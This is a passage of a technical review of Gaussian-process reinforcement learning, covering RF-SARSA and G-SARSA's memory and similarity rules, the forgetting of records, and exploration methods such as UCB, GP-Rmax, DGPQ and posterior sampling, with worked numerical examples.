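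The replacement rule treats a particle as positive if the SARSA correction raised the table entry or left it unchanged, and as negative if the correction lowered it. A new particle can replace a stored one only if both have the same sign and the kernel value between them reaches a threshold. A positive particle must also have a higher fitness value than the one it replaces, and a negative particle a lower one. Memory therefore keeps the best positive particles as examples to follow and the worst negative ones as examples to avoid.

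Chiu and Huber note that this rule assumes initial fitness values are not overestimated. Suppose a positive particle has a fitness value of 50 and the true value is 20. Later positive particles with labels of 20 or 30 cannot replace it. Downward corrections do create negative particles in the same place, and if one has a label of 20, the GP predicts about 35 there, which reduces the error from 30 to about 15.

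Keeping the highest label also turns random errors into an upward bias, as choosing the highest of several action values does. The bias is probably smaller here because labels from one table entry are correlated.

The published update adds a particle only by replacing another. Taken literally, it discards any experience that resembles nothing in memory, even though such experiences would add the most to what the agent knows. The agent in the navigation tests presumably fills its empty memory slots first.

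### Acting on the mean everywhere

To choose a move, RF-SARSA pairs the agent's current position with each of the 12 clock directions and computes the posterior mean for every pair. It then selects a direction by softmax, with a temperature that falls until the agent is almost greedy. The GP also provides a variance, but RF-SARSA does not use it.

Far from all particles, the 12 predictions are close to the prior mean of zero. At a high temperature the agent then picks almost uniformly, as it would with a random fallback. At lower temperatures, small differences between the predictions have a larger effect. If the GP predicts 0.11 for one direction and 0 for another, the odds of choosing the first over the second are 1.1 to 1 at a temperature of 1, but about 60,000 to 1 at 0.01. The agent then consistently moves in a direction that depends on the weak influence of distant particles.

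In the basic navigation test, the agent crosses a 5-by-5-unit square divided into 25 cells. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, so the shortest path has a return of about 94. Steps vary in length from 0.8 to 1.2 units, and the agent can move in 12 directions. Each cell holds at most three positive and three negative particles, or 150 across the whole square. At least half of the directions in every cell therefore have no particle, and the agent has to infer their values from other particles.

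Chiu and Huber plot the direction the trained agent prefers at points throughout the square. Along the diagonal from start to goal, the arrows follow the shortest path. In the top row and the right-hand column, especially near the corners, some arrows point the wrong way. The policy had settled before the agent explored these areas thoroughly. Chiu and Huber consider this desirable because an agent should be able to find a good policy quickly without visiting the whole state space.

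That trade-off is reasonable in this test, where the agent always starts in the same corner and loses 1 point for a wrong turn. In the harder maps, the penalty for hitting an obstacle is 100 points. On a 7-by-5 map with two blocked cells, an agent with a single squared-exponential kernel kept well clear of the obstacles. An agent that multiplied separate kernels for states and actions passed closer to the obstacles to shorten its path. On a 9-by-9 map with many obstacles, the agent learned the necessary detour, but its preferred directions were again distorted in a few places far from the route.

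Chiu and Huber report that even in these places the agent tended to steer away from obstacles. Their only evidence is the plot of arrows, and they don't report collision counts or returns from other starting points. Random errors in its moves can push the agent off its usual route, so its behaviour off that route matters more when a mistake carries a penalty of 100.

### The similarity test in G-SARSA

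G-SARSA sorts its particles into clusters, which Chiu and Huber call abstract actions. It does this with spectral clustering, a method that treats the kernel matrix as a network of weighted links and cuts it where the links are weak. The agent learns a value for each cluster and uses these values to choose one. It then turns the chosen cluster into a concrete action:

1. It takes a particle from the cluster, with state $s'$ and action $a$.
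2. It copies $a$ into its present state $s$ to form a hypothetical pair.
3. It accepts the pair if $k\big((s,a),(s',a)\big) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold.
4. If several particles pass, it uses the action of the most similar one. If none passes, it takes a random action.

The same action appears on both sides of the comparison, so its part of the similarity is always at the maximum. For a product of a state kernel and an action kernel, each equal to 1 for identical inputs,

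$$k\big((s,a),(s',a)\big) = \sigma_f^2\,k_s(s,s')\,k_a(a,a) = \sigma_f^2\,k_s(s,s')$$

The test therefore measures only how new the state is. It can't detect a new action or a new combination of state and action, but it rarely needs to, because the agent only carries out actions that it remembers from similar states. A driver who followed this rule would have no memory of pulling the handbrake on a motorway, and would remember reversing only in car parks, which are too unlike motorways to pass the test. In this respect G-SARSA resembles batch-constrained Q-learning, which also proposes actions like those recorded in similar states.

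A new state passes the test if the kernel gives almost no weight to what is new about it. In the braking example, with a temperature length-scale of 200 degrees, the icy road would match the summer records, and the agent would brake on ice as it did on dry asphalt. With a length-scale of 10 degrees, the agent would find no match and act at random.

A match also doesn't mean that the remembered action was good. The agent favours clusters with high values, but the most similar particle within a cluster may record a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, Chiu and Huber describe the agent as taking the matching action with the highest fitness value, which would reduce this risk.

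### What passing the test implies

The similarity test doesn't use the posterior variance, but a pair that passes cannot have a large one. Suppose the memory holds one noise-free particle whose correlation with the hypothetical pair is $\rho$. The posterior variance at that pair is

$$v = \sigma_f^2 - \frac{(\rho\,\sigma_f^2)^2}{\sigma_f^2} = \sigma_f^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

At a correlation of 0.8, this is 36% of the prior variance, and more particles can only reduce it. The table gives this upper limit for other thresholds, and the distance each allows under a squared-exponential kernel.

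| Required correlation | Greatest distance, in length-scales | Most variance that can remain | Most standard deviation that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 2% | 14% |

Even a strict-looking threshold of 0.8 leaves considerable uncertainty. If the prior standard deviation is 10, a pair that just passes can still have a standard deviation of 6, meaning that up to 36% of the prior variance remains. If the labels are noisy and the noise variance equals the signal variance, that limit rises to 68%.

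A state-action pair can fail the test even when its variance is small, because the test looks at one particle at a time. Suppose two noise-free particles lie on either side of the pair, each 0.7 length-scales away. Each has a correlation of 0.78 with the pair, so both fail at a threshold of 0.8. Together, however, they leave only 11% of the prior variance, which is less than a single particle that just passes would leave. The agent would act at random even though the GP could interpolate well there. If the length-scale is short, this can happen to the driver who has braked at 50 and 52 km/h and now has to brake at 51.

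Chiu and Huber write the test as a comparison between $\tau$ and the kernel value, not the correlation. The agent refits the kernel periodically, so the correlation needed to pass a fixed threshold can change. With a signal variance of 100, a threshold of 80 requires a correlation of 0.8. If refitting raises the signal variance to 200, a correlation of 0.4 is enough. If refitting lowers it to 70, even an exact repeat of a remembered situation fails the test, and the agent always acts at random. Dividing the kernel value by the signal variance would prevent this. Chiu and Huber do not list a threshold among the settings for their G-SARSA experiment.

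### Acting when no memory matches

Choosing actions at random removes the bias towards those with overestimated values, but the agent can still take bad ones. Suppose the agent reaches a landing unlike anything in its memory and can take four actions, one of which leads down the stairs. If it chooses at random, it will go down the stairs a quarter of the time. A greedy agent might always or never go down them, depending on its prior mean and on distant records in its memory.

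The agent also acts at random in more cases than the description of the fallback suggests, because it searches only the cluster it has chosen. If no particle there matches, it acts at random even if another cluster contains an almost identical situation. Chiu and Huber acknowledge that this may seem undesirable when other clusters are available, but defend it as exploration the agent needs.

The agent then has to label the new particle. Chiu and Huber reject using the GP's own prediction for the random action, because it would leave out the reward the agent has just received. That prediction is also an extrapolation, and storing it as a label would make a guess look like a measurement, as in the corridor example.

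Instead, the agent uses the reward to update the value of the cluster it chose, although the random action did not come from that cluster. If a fraction $\beta$ of its choices find a match, with average reward $r_T$, and the rest earn an average of $r_R$, the average reward credited to the cluster is

$$\beta r_T + (1-\beta) r_R$$

With $r_T$ at 100 and $r_R$ at −50, this is 70 if 80% of the choices find a match and 10 if 40% do. A cluster of good actions that rarely apply therefore looks poor, which usefully steers the agent away from clusters that often leave it acting at random. Chiu and Huber assume that each cluster gets a fair share of random rewards and that successful matches come to dominate. They leave the effect of unequal shares to later work.

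The error in the particle's own label can be larger. Suppose the table value for the present cell and cluster is 100 and the learning rate is 0.1. The random action earns −50 and nothing follows. The table value becomes

$$100 + 0.1 \times (-50 - 100) = 85$$

The published algorithm stores this number as the random action's fitness value. The agent therefore records an action that earned −50 as worth 85, and the GP uses that value to estimate the values of similar pairs.

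If the designer already has a working controller, the agent can fall back on it instead of on random actions. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) presents an agent called PI-SRL whose memory is much like G-SARSA's. Each stored case holds a state, an action and a value. A state counts as known if its distance to the nearest stored state is at most a threshold, and the agent then repeats the stored action, adding a little random noise once it starts looking for improvements. In an unknown state, the existing controller takes over until the agent returns to a known one. The controller may be far from optimal, but its actions should be safer than random ones.

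García and Fernández set the threshold to the average distance between successive states when the controller runs the task. They warn that with a wrong threshold, the agent can mistake an unknown state for a known one, which can lead to damage. In a simulated parking task, the agent first learned to imitate the controller. By about the 40th to 50th attempt, it took almost every step from memory, and neither of the two learning runs they plot had a collision. G-SARSA's main advantage over this scheme is that it does not require such a controller.

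### The task-scheduling test

Chiu and Huber test G-SARSA on assigning computing jobs to servers. Each job has three numeric features, including its type, and each server has six, including the type of job it accepts and its free memory. A job fails if the server doesn't accept its type or lacks capacity. The agent uses ten clusters and rebuilds them every ten steps at first, then less often.

Chiu and Huber compare G-SARSA with a random policy and with a simplified version of HTCondor, an existing scheduling system. G-SARSA learned to earn almost as much per episode as the simplified HTCondor, which assigns a job only after ensuring that the types match. G-SARSA had to learn the value of matching. In their examples of its learned clusters, fitness values are 120 to 135 for matching types and about −50 for mismatches.

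This task shows why the similarity test needs a suitable length-scale. If the job types enter the kernel as the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the length-scale is 2, adjacent types have a correlation of 0.88. At a threshold of 0.8, the agent would copy an assignment from a type 2 job to a type 3 job, where it would fail. At a length-scale of 1, the correlation is 0.61 and the agent would not copy the assignment. The large difference in fitness values should shorten the fitted length-scale once the agent has seen enough mismatches.

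The result does not show whether the random fallback helps. Chiu and Huber do not compare G-SARSA with a version that, when no particle matches, uses the GP's prediction or searches the other clusters. They also do not report how often the fallback occurred. The random policy they compare G-SARSA with chooses randomly in every state. Their navigation tests use RF-SARSA, which has no fallback. In the scheduling task, the next job does not depend on the previous assignment, so the test cannot show how a bad random action affects later states.

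### What the memory keeps

A similarity test can only compare the present state with experiences that are still in memory. If the agent deletes its only record of a situation, the test will treat that situation as new. This can happen gradually under RF-SARSA's replacement rule. With a required correlation of 0.8, each replacement can move a particle by up to 0.67 length-scales. After three moves of that size in the same direction, the particle's correlation with its original position is 0.13.

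When its memory is full, PI-SRL deletes the cases it has used least often. García and Fernández concede that this may erase valuable experience of rare situations. PI-SRL can tolerate the loss because the controller takes over when such a situation recurs. If G-SARSA lost the same cases, it would take a random action in that situation.

Other methods choose what to keep by its value. Bloor, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *A Subset Selection Strategy for Gaussian Process Q-Learning of Process Optimization*, train each GP on a subset $V$ of the recorded state-action pairs, drawn with probability

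$$P(V) \propto \det(K_V)\prod_{x\in V} q(x)^2$$

This is a determinantal point process. The matrix $K_V$ holds the kernel values within the subset, and $q$ is a quality score that is higher for better results. For two pairs with a signal variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, the determinant is $1-\rho^2$. For near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, this is about 0.02, while a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.99. The rule therefore favours subsets that are varied and successful, and Bloor and colleagues describe this as a natural way to forget poor data.

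Moss, Ober and Picheny (2023), in *Inducing Point Allocation for Sparse Gaussian Processes in High-Throughput Bayesian Optimisation*, use the same formula to choose the inducing points of a GP that searches for the maximum of a function. They prove that a greedy version of the selection repeatedly adds the point with the highest

$$q(x)\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of a noise-free GP that knows only the points selected so far. A point is therefore worth keeping if it is good and the points already kept say little about it. For noise-free data, they suggest using the difference between a result and the worst result as the quality score. The worst record then has a score of zero, so the procedure passes it over however unusual it is.

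In value learning, this can remove the record the agent most needs. Suppose the agent on the landing has tried action 0 (worth −10), action 1 (worth −12) and action 3, the stairs (worth −50), but can keep only two of the three records. The records' quality scores are 40, 38 and 0, respectively, so it keeps actions 0 and 1. Selecting for variety alone would always keep the stairs, because that record is the least like the others. The table shows the resulting predictions for a prior mean of 0, a signal variance of 100, and a noise variance and length-scale of 1.

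| Records kept | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (stairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −9.9 | −12.0 | −31.0 | −49.5 |
| Actions 0 and 1 (quality and variety) | −10.0 | −11.9 | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| Actions 0 and 3 (variety alone) | −9.9 | −12.4 | −31.2 | −49.5 |

After forgetting the stairs, a greedy agent takes them again. Dropping the record of action 1 makes almost no difference, because the other two records happen to predict that action's value well.

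Dropping a record moves the prediction towards what the prior and the remaining records imply, so the harm depends on the prior mean. With a prior mean of −60, the agent that kept only actions 0 and 1 would predict −55.9 for the stairs and correctly choose action 0. Forgetting poor results is also less risky in the chemical reactor that Bloor and colleagues simulate, because the reward is the amount of product, which cannot be negative, and a prior mean of zero would therefore be pessimistic. Their algorithm also keeps the full dataset and selects a new subset after each batch, so a record left out of one subset can return in a later one.

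Moss and colleagues warn against forgetting too much, because the model needs some accuracy everywhere or the search will return to areas it has already found to be poor. Their method still fits the GP to all the data, and only the summary concentrates on promising regions. Bloor and colleagues instead leave the unselected records out of the fit.

On the reactor, Bloor and colleagues started with 10, 20 or 30 recorded runs and added 25 batches of training. With 30 initial runs, their agent performed nearly as well as a controller with a perfect model of the reactor. It also outperformed an earlier GP method that kept all its data. But the earlier method explored differently and learned from complete returns instead of bootstrapped targets, and Bloor and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the bootstrapped targets. The comparison therefore does not show how much the subset selection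 contributed, or whether it led the agent to repeat mistakes it had forgotten.

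## Exploration that gathers the missing data

An agent that keeps acting while it learns can replace a bad extrapolation with an observation. In the staircase example, the agent has found that action 0 is worth −10. It predicts −0.1 for action 3, the stairs, which are really worth −50. This overestimate leads the agent to take the stairs, and it falls. After that one visit, the prediction for the stairs drops to −49.5, the prediction for the neighbouring action 2 drops from −1.3 to −31.2, and the agent goes back to action 0.

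A greedy agent doesn't correct an underestimate, because it avoids actions that look worse than the one it already prefers. Suppose action 0 is worth +10, so the GP predicts 0.1 for action 3, but action 3 is really worth 50. The agent repeats action 0. After 100 repeats, the prediction for action 3 is still 0.1 and its standard deviation is still 10, because none of the new records are near it. An unlucky first trial can have the same effect, since the agent may never return to a good action that once gave a low reward. The errors that persist in a greedy online learner therefore tend to be underestimates.

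An offline learner corrects neither kind of error, because it collects no new rewards.

*Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that even an online learner may have too little data about states that are hard to reach, because it influences which states it samples only through its choice of actions.

### What random actions can and cannot find

The simplest way to find underestimated actions is to act at random occasionally. With 12 actions and a 10% chance of a random choice, an epsilon-greedy agent takes a particular non-greedy action with probability 0.1/12, or about once in 120 visits to a state. That is often enough if a single such action leads to the reward, but if the reward requires five in a row, the probability of taking all five is $(1/120)^5$, about 4 in 100 billion.

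A GP's ability to generalise improves these odds, but not by enough. If any of three neighbouring directions would work at each step, the probability of getting all five right rises 243-fold, to about 1 in 100 million. An agent that acts at random on every step does far better, finding one exact sequence of five about once in 249,000 attempts, because it doesn't return to its greedy action in between. G-SARSA's random fallback has the same odds while no memory matches.

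Whether random actions explore well enough depends on the task. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) uses the covering length, the number of steps an exploration policy needs to visit every state-action pair with probability at least one half, from any starting point. If this number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, Q-learning with that policy finds a near-optimal solution in polynomial time. In a corridor of 20 cells where the agent can step left or right, a random walk reaches the far end after about 400 steps on average. If every step left sends the agent back to the start, it needs about 2.1 million. With 40 cells, the ordinary walk takes about 1,600 steps and the walk with resets takes about 2 trillion.

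One advantage of random actions over exploration guided by a GP is that their coverage doesn't depend on the model being right. In the braking example, a temperature length-scale of 200 degrees gives the icy road a low variance, so a rule that favors high variance won't prioritize testing the brakes there. Uncertainty also can't guide a robot that has stored only zeros and whose refitted GP predicts a standard deviation of zero everywhere. Random actions can expose both mistakes, which is a good reason for including random inputs in heteroscedastic GP Q-learning, which otherwise explores by posterior sampling.

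Random actions are also dangerous because they ignore the model. On the landing with four actions, a 10% chance of a random choice sends the agent down the stairs on 2.5% of its visits, however accurately it has estimated the value of doing so. Over 100 visits, it has a 92% chance of falling at least once. In a chemical plant or on a road, that risk may rule out random actions altogether, and a learner with a fixed dataset cannot take them.

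### Exponentially slow learning

An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with high probability, the number of steps on which it acts noticeably worse than the best policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, the required accuracy and the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Grande, Walsh and How, 2014) shows that earlier model-free GP methods are not PAC-MDP, because in the worst case they need an exponential number of steps to find an optimal policy.

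Poor exploration can cause this, as in the corridor that sends the agent back to the start. The way a GP averages its labels can cause it too, even if there is nothing to explore. Suppose there is one state and one action, every reward is 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The prior mean is 10, the signal variance is 100 and the noise variance is 1. After each step, the learner computes a Bellman target from its current estimate and stores it permanently. The Kalman gain for the $n$-th target is then

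$$\frac{1}{n + \sigma^2/\sigma_f^2} = \frac{1}{n+0.01}$$

and each update multiplies the estimate by $1 - 0.1/(n+0.01)$. The true value is 0, but the estimate takes about 540 steps to fall from 10 to 5. The early targets were computed from estimates that were too high, and the GP keeps averaging them in as if they were valid measurements. With a discount factor of 0.99, halving the error takes roughly $10^{30}$ steps, because the number grows about as fast as $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$.

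Delaying the updates removes the problem. Suppose the learner computes ten targets from a frozen estimate, replaces the estimate with their average, discards the targets and starts again. Each round multiplies the error by the discount factor $\gamma$. Halving the error takes 7 rounds (70 steps) when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 rounds (690 steps) when $\gamma = 0.99$.

This slowdown occurs only if old targets stay in the data after the estimates used to compute them have changed. Heteroscedastic GP Q-learning recomputes every target after each episode, and GPSARSA has no targets, so neither has this problem. Either could still fail in the corridor with resets if it explored only by taking an occasional random action.

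### Adding the uncertainty instead of subtracting it

Directed exploration sends the agent where its estimates are uncertain. A common rule picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, $\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$. The bonus $\kappa\,\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty penalty with its sign reversed. The table applies both the bonus and the penalty to the example in which the agent has tried only action 0 and found it to be worth +10.

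| Score used to choose | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 9.9 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 11.9 | 22.0 | 21.2 | 20.1 |
| Mean minus 2 standard deviations | 7.9 | −9.9 | −18.5 | −19.9 |

With the penalty, the agent repeats action 0. With the bonus, every untried action scores higher than action 0, and the agent starts with action 1, which has high uncertainty and a promising neighbour. Suppose the true values of actions 0 to 3 are 10, 6, 3 and 0. The agent tries action 1, then action 3, then action 2, and then returns to action 0 permanently. Over the three trials, it earns 21 less than it would have by repeating action 0. If action 3 were worth 50, the agent would discover this on its second trial and keep choosing it.

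Whether to add or subtract uncertainty depends on whether the agent can tolerate a mistake and learn from it. Online, an optimistic mistake leads to one bad outcome, which the agent records and learns not to repeat, while offline the mistake is never recorded. Optimism also doesn't protect against severe outcomes, because the stairs get as large a bonus as a harmless unknown action.

The bonus must also be included in the Bellman targets so that an agent can head for an unexplored place several steps away. In the corridor example, where action 0 on the landing is worth −10, a bonus of two standard deviations raises the score for the unexplored stairs to 19.9 and the target for the corridor to 17.9. Bootstrapping spreads this deliberate overestimate back to earlier states, as it does accidental ones, and the agent walks to the landing to test it.

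A high prior mean is the other way to be optimistic. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no action can be worth more than 10, so a prior mean of 10 makes every untried action look at least as good as any other. Kumaraswamy, Schlegel and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Dependent Upper-Confidence Bounds for Directed Exploration*, object that optimistic starting values encourage exploration only early in learning, so the agent stops exploring even if the task later changes. They also found that such optimism can be accidental. In least-squares value learning, a regulariser added only to keep a matrix invertible had been encouraging exploration, much as a GP's prior mean of zero does when every step carries a penalty.

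They also show why the width of the bound should vary. If one action has noisy rewards and another has almost constant ones, using a single noise level for both makes the agent repeat the predictable action far more often than necessary. Their bounds are wide because they don't require Gaussian errors or independent samples. At 95% confidence the multiplier is 4.6, compared with 1.6 for Gaussian errors.

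### Optimism about the dynamics: GP-Rmax

R-max is an older algorithm for tasks with finitely many states. According to *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it starts from a model in which every action in every state returns the maximum reward, and follows the best policy for that model. The agent therefore visits places it has not yet tested, and the model becomes realistic as data arrive.

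*Gaussian processes for sample efficient reinforcement learning with RMAX-like exploration* (Jung and Stone, 2012) extends the idea to continuous states. Its algorithm, GP-Rmax, trains one GP for each combination of an action and a state variable to predict how much the action changes that variable. The GPs' variances are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the largest across the state variables is the uncertainty $c$ of a state-action pair. A planner then solves the Bellman equation on a grid and favours uncertain pairs, for example by giving weight $c$ to the highest possible return and weight $1-c$ to the return the model predicts. If these returns are 10 and 2, a pair with an uncertainty of 0.9 scores 9.2 and one with an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 2.8.

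Jung and Stone use GPs to model the dynamics because physical dynamics are usually smooth, while the maximum in the Bellman equation can give the value function sharp discontinuities. A GP can learn the dynamics from a few transitions, and the planner can then evaluate the value function at any number of grid points without further experience. This avoids fitting a smooth kernel to values that jump at a wall.

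The method assumes that the designer knows the reward function, that actions are discrete, and that transitions are deterministic and smooth. Transitions are not smooth at the wall, where two nearby positions can lead to very different outcomes. The grid also limits the method to a few state variables, because 50 points per variable makes 2,500 points for two variables and about 16 billion for six.

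Jung and Stone see an advantage in a GP's uncertainty depending on the function being learned. The fitted length-scale grows when the function is simple, so the agent avoids the unnecessary exploration that a method based only on data density would continue. This is an advantage when the function stays simple outside the data, but the same mechanism makes a GP predict that ice will behave like dry asphalt.

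They tested the algorithm on four standard benchmarks and gave up theoretical guarantees for practical performance. Grande and colleagues later supplied a guarantee by proving that GP-Rmax is PAC-MDP. Their proof uses the fact that GPs are KWIK ("knows what it knows") learnable. A KWIK learner either predicts accurately or signals that it cannot, and the number of such signals is limited.

### Delayed updates in DGPQ

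Grande and colleagues also introduced DGPQ, a model-free method that is PAC-MDP. Its name refers to Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm for finite tasks. *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* describes Delayed Q-learning as keeping separate values for exploring and exploiting, using them to decide which to do, and updating them cautiously. DGPQ similarly maintains two GPs. The values it acts on start at their maximum and change only after a delay, while the learner gathers evidence. The delay prevents the problem in the one-state example, where a target based on an outdated estimate affects the average indefinitely. Because DGPQ needs no planning, it can act in real time, which Grande and colleagues demonstrated on an aircraft simulator with five state dimensions.

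In tests by Kumaraswamy and colleagues, DGPQ learned quickly at first on River Swim, where the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward. It did worse on Puddle World, and its results varied more between runs. Their own method, which uses upper confidence bounds, outperformed DGPQ overall.

Fan, Chen and Wang (2018) say in *Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Process* that DGPQ still lacks efficient exploration. This is compatible with the PAC-MDP proof, because a polynomial bound can be very large. The standard bound for Delayed Q-learning grows with the eighth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, contributing a factor of 100 million at a discount factor of 0.9.

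Some exploration is unavoidable. With a table of $S$ states and $A$ actions, every algorithm needs a number of exploratory steps proportional to $SA$ on some task. A GP can do better only because its kernel assumes that nearby state-action pairs have similar values. If each variable spans ten length-scales, two variables give about 100 regions to explore, and seven give about 10 million.

### Kernel value iteration with a bonus

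Kernel optimistic value iteration fits a regression to the Bellman targets at each time step, working backwards, and adds a multiple of the standard deviation to every estimate. Theorists judge such methods by their regret, the total return they lose compared with the best policy. Bloor and colleagues note that the regret of this approach is order-optimal for Matérn kernels, meaning that no algorithm can make it grow more slowly with the number of episodes $n$, apart from logarithmic factors. For $d$ state and action variables and smoothness $\nu$, the average loss per episode then shrinks roughly as

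$$n^{-\frac{\nu}{2\nu+d}}$$

With $\nu = 5/2$, halving the bound on average regret per episode takes about 7 times as many episodes for two variables and 28 times as many for seven. The corresponding factors for the value error in heteroscedastic GP Q-learning were 650 without a noise schedule and 19,000 with one. The two guarantees differ in scope, because the value-error bound has to hold at every state-action pair in a region, including bad ones, while an optimistic agent can stop learning about an action once that action's upper bound falls below the value of a better one.

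The regret bound still requires the Bellman backup to produce functions that satisfy the kernel's smoothness assumptions, and a value function with jumps violates them. The method also recomputes its values only between episodes, so with a budget of 1,000 steps and episodes of 200 steps, it can use what it has learned only four times.

### Acting on a random draw

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, draws one function from the posterior and acts as if it were true. In the four-action example with a stored value of +10, a draw ranks action 3 above action 0 about one time in six. Epsilon-greedy exploration with a 10% chance of a random choice takes action 3 one time in 40. Posterior sampling also stops trying an action once the data show it is bad, whereas epsilon-greedy keeps trying it at the same rate.

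Its larger advantage appears over several steps. Suppose a reward lies behind five actions, each of which looks as unpromising as action 3. If one draw makes all five look good together, the agent follows the whole route, and the probability of this can be as high as 1 in 6. With an independent draw at every step, it is about 1 in 8,000. Heteroscedastic GP Q-learning is closer to the second case. It gives each time step its own GP with an independent prior and draws a separate function from each, so the draws themselves don't make the agent persist with an unusual plan.

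Several works bound the regret of posterior sampling with GPs:

- Chowdhury and Gopalan (2018), in *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, cover both an optimistic and a posterior-sampling algorithm with GP priors on the rewards and transitions, and show that the regret of each grows more slowly than the number of steps.
- Bayrooti and colleagues prove a bound of order $\sqrt{KH\,\Gamma(KH)}$ over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the observations can reveal about the unknown functions. With a squared-exponential kernel $\Gamma$ grows only logarithmically, so four times as many episodes roughly halve the average loss.
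- Fan and colleagues sample values directly, without a model of the dynamics, and give a bound of order $\sqrt{HT}$ over $T$ steps for deterministic transitions.

The last bound needs caution because one step of its proof assumes that the policy that looks best under the sampled values is worth, on average, what the sample predicts. Choosing the policy that looks best makes that prediction too high. In the earlier example with ten untried actions, the highest sampled value averaged 15, but the action it belonged to was worth 0 on average.

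Fan and colleagues also argue for training on failed demonstrations. They show that, for a given amount of data, a GP's average variance over the states an agent will meet is lowest when the training states follow the same distribution as those states. A beginner meets many states that an expert never enters, so expert demonstrations alone leave the GP uncertain where the beginner needs guidance.

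### Collecting new data after offline training

A compromise is to train offline first and then let the agent collect a limited amount of new data. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published in February 2026, uses a GP's variance to decide where. In its theoretical algorithm, the learner repeatedly queries the state with the highest posterior standard deviation. After $T$ queries, the loss compared with the best policy is at most proportional to

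$$\left(\beta_T + \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma_T}{T}}$$

where $\beta_T$ is the multiplier of a confidence bound, $L$ measures how errors carry over through the Bellman backup and $\Gamma_T$ is again the information the queries can provide.

The theorem assumes that the learner can query any state, which requires a simulator that can start anywhere. It also treats the errors in Bellman targets as independent noise, although targets with similar next states share an error. And because the variance doesn't depend on the labels, a learner with a fixed kernel could choose all its query states before seeing any rewards. It would explore low-value states as thoroughly as promising ones.

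The experiments use a more practical version. The agent starts from the task's normal starting positions and usually follows a policy trained with a standard offline method. On exploratory steps, it considers 32 candidate actions near the policy's choice and takes the one whose next state has the most uncertain value. The GP only guides data collection and never controls the robot. The table averages the reported scores over the tasks in each group. "Offline only" agents collect no new data, and the random baseline collects new data by taking uniformly random actions.

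| Tasks | Offline only | With random data | With GP-guided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6) | 38.3 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| Maze2D (6) | −6.2 | 50.2 | 134.7 |
| AntMaze (4) | 62.7 | 57.8 | 76.4 |

On the locomotion tasks, almost all the improvement came from simply having new data, and GP guidance added 0.1 to 3.4 points. On Maze2D, where a point must find its way to a goal, GP guidance added 41 to 109 points. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, random data lowered the average score, while GP-guided data raised it.

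The large effect on the mazes may come partly from how the researchers prepared the data. They removed or cut short recorded trips that entered chosen regions, which leaves the kind of gap that a GP's variance detects well. Gaps in real data may be less obvious, for instance when an input never varied. The comparison also includes no other way of finding gaps, such as disagreement among several networks, so it is stronger evidence for directed exploration than for GPs. The scores also don't measure whether the agent had accidents while collecting data, which would matter for a physical robot sent deliberately into unfamiliar states.

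### Widening the choice of actions in unfamiliar states

A GP can also tell an agent when to stop relying on its preferred actions. Horprasert, Apriaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Process Diffusion Policy*, combine a GP with a diffusion model, a neural network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The diffusion model learns to imitate a dataset. The GP stores the states of the best recorded run, each with the action that scored highest, under a learned Q-function, among several candidates from the diffusion model. It predicts actions, not values, and pulls the diffusion model's output towards its prediction:

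$$\mu_\theta - \Sigma_\theta\,\Sigma_\omega^{-1}(\mu_\theta - \mu_\omega)$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\Sigma_\theta$ are the mean and variance of one noise-removal step, and $\mu_\omega$ and $\Sigma_\omega$ are those of the GP's prediction. In a familiar state, $\Sigma_\omega$ is small and the GP pulls the action strongly towards $\mu_\omega$. In an unfamiliar state, the pull weakens and the agent samples from the wider range of actions in the dataset. Far from the data, the GP still pulls the action towards its prior mean of zero. Horprasert and colleagues say that this pull vanishes, but it is negligible only if the prior variance is much larger than $\Sigma_\theta$.

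They tested the method on the two-legged robot Walker2d by disabling one leg until the robot fell, then restoring the leg. The table gives total rewards over ten runs of each method. SAC-S is the randomised agent that produced the dataset, SAC-D is the same agent without randomness, and Diffusion-QL is an earlier diffusion method.

| Method | Normal, average | After the fault, average | After the fault, best run |
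|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-S | 4,581 | 1,900 | 2,519 |
| SAC-D | 5,368 | 1,983 | 1,983 |
| Diffusion-QL | 5,326 | 1,764 | 1,893 |
| GP diffusion policy | 5,302 | 2,358 | 4,225 |

The paper's headline improvement of 68% to 123% compares each method's best run. The averages differ by 19% to 34%, and one run accounts for much of that difference. The GP policy's other nine runs average 2,150, which is 8% more than SAC-D.

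The experiment doesn't test the diffusion model without the GP, so it can't show whether the weakening pull caused the recovery. It also covers only one robot and one kind of fault. The agent doesn't update its policy after the fall, so it varies its behaviour without learning from the result. The researchers add that the unfamiliar states must be new to the GP but present in the diffusion model's larger dataset, because otherwise the diffusion model's output may be unreliable. The method therefore helps with situations that are in the larger dataset but not in the best run, while a situation missing from all the data still requires new experience.
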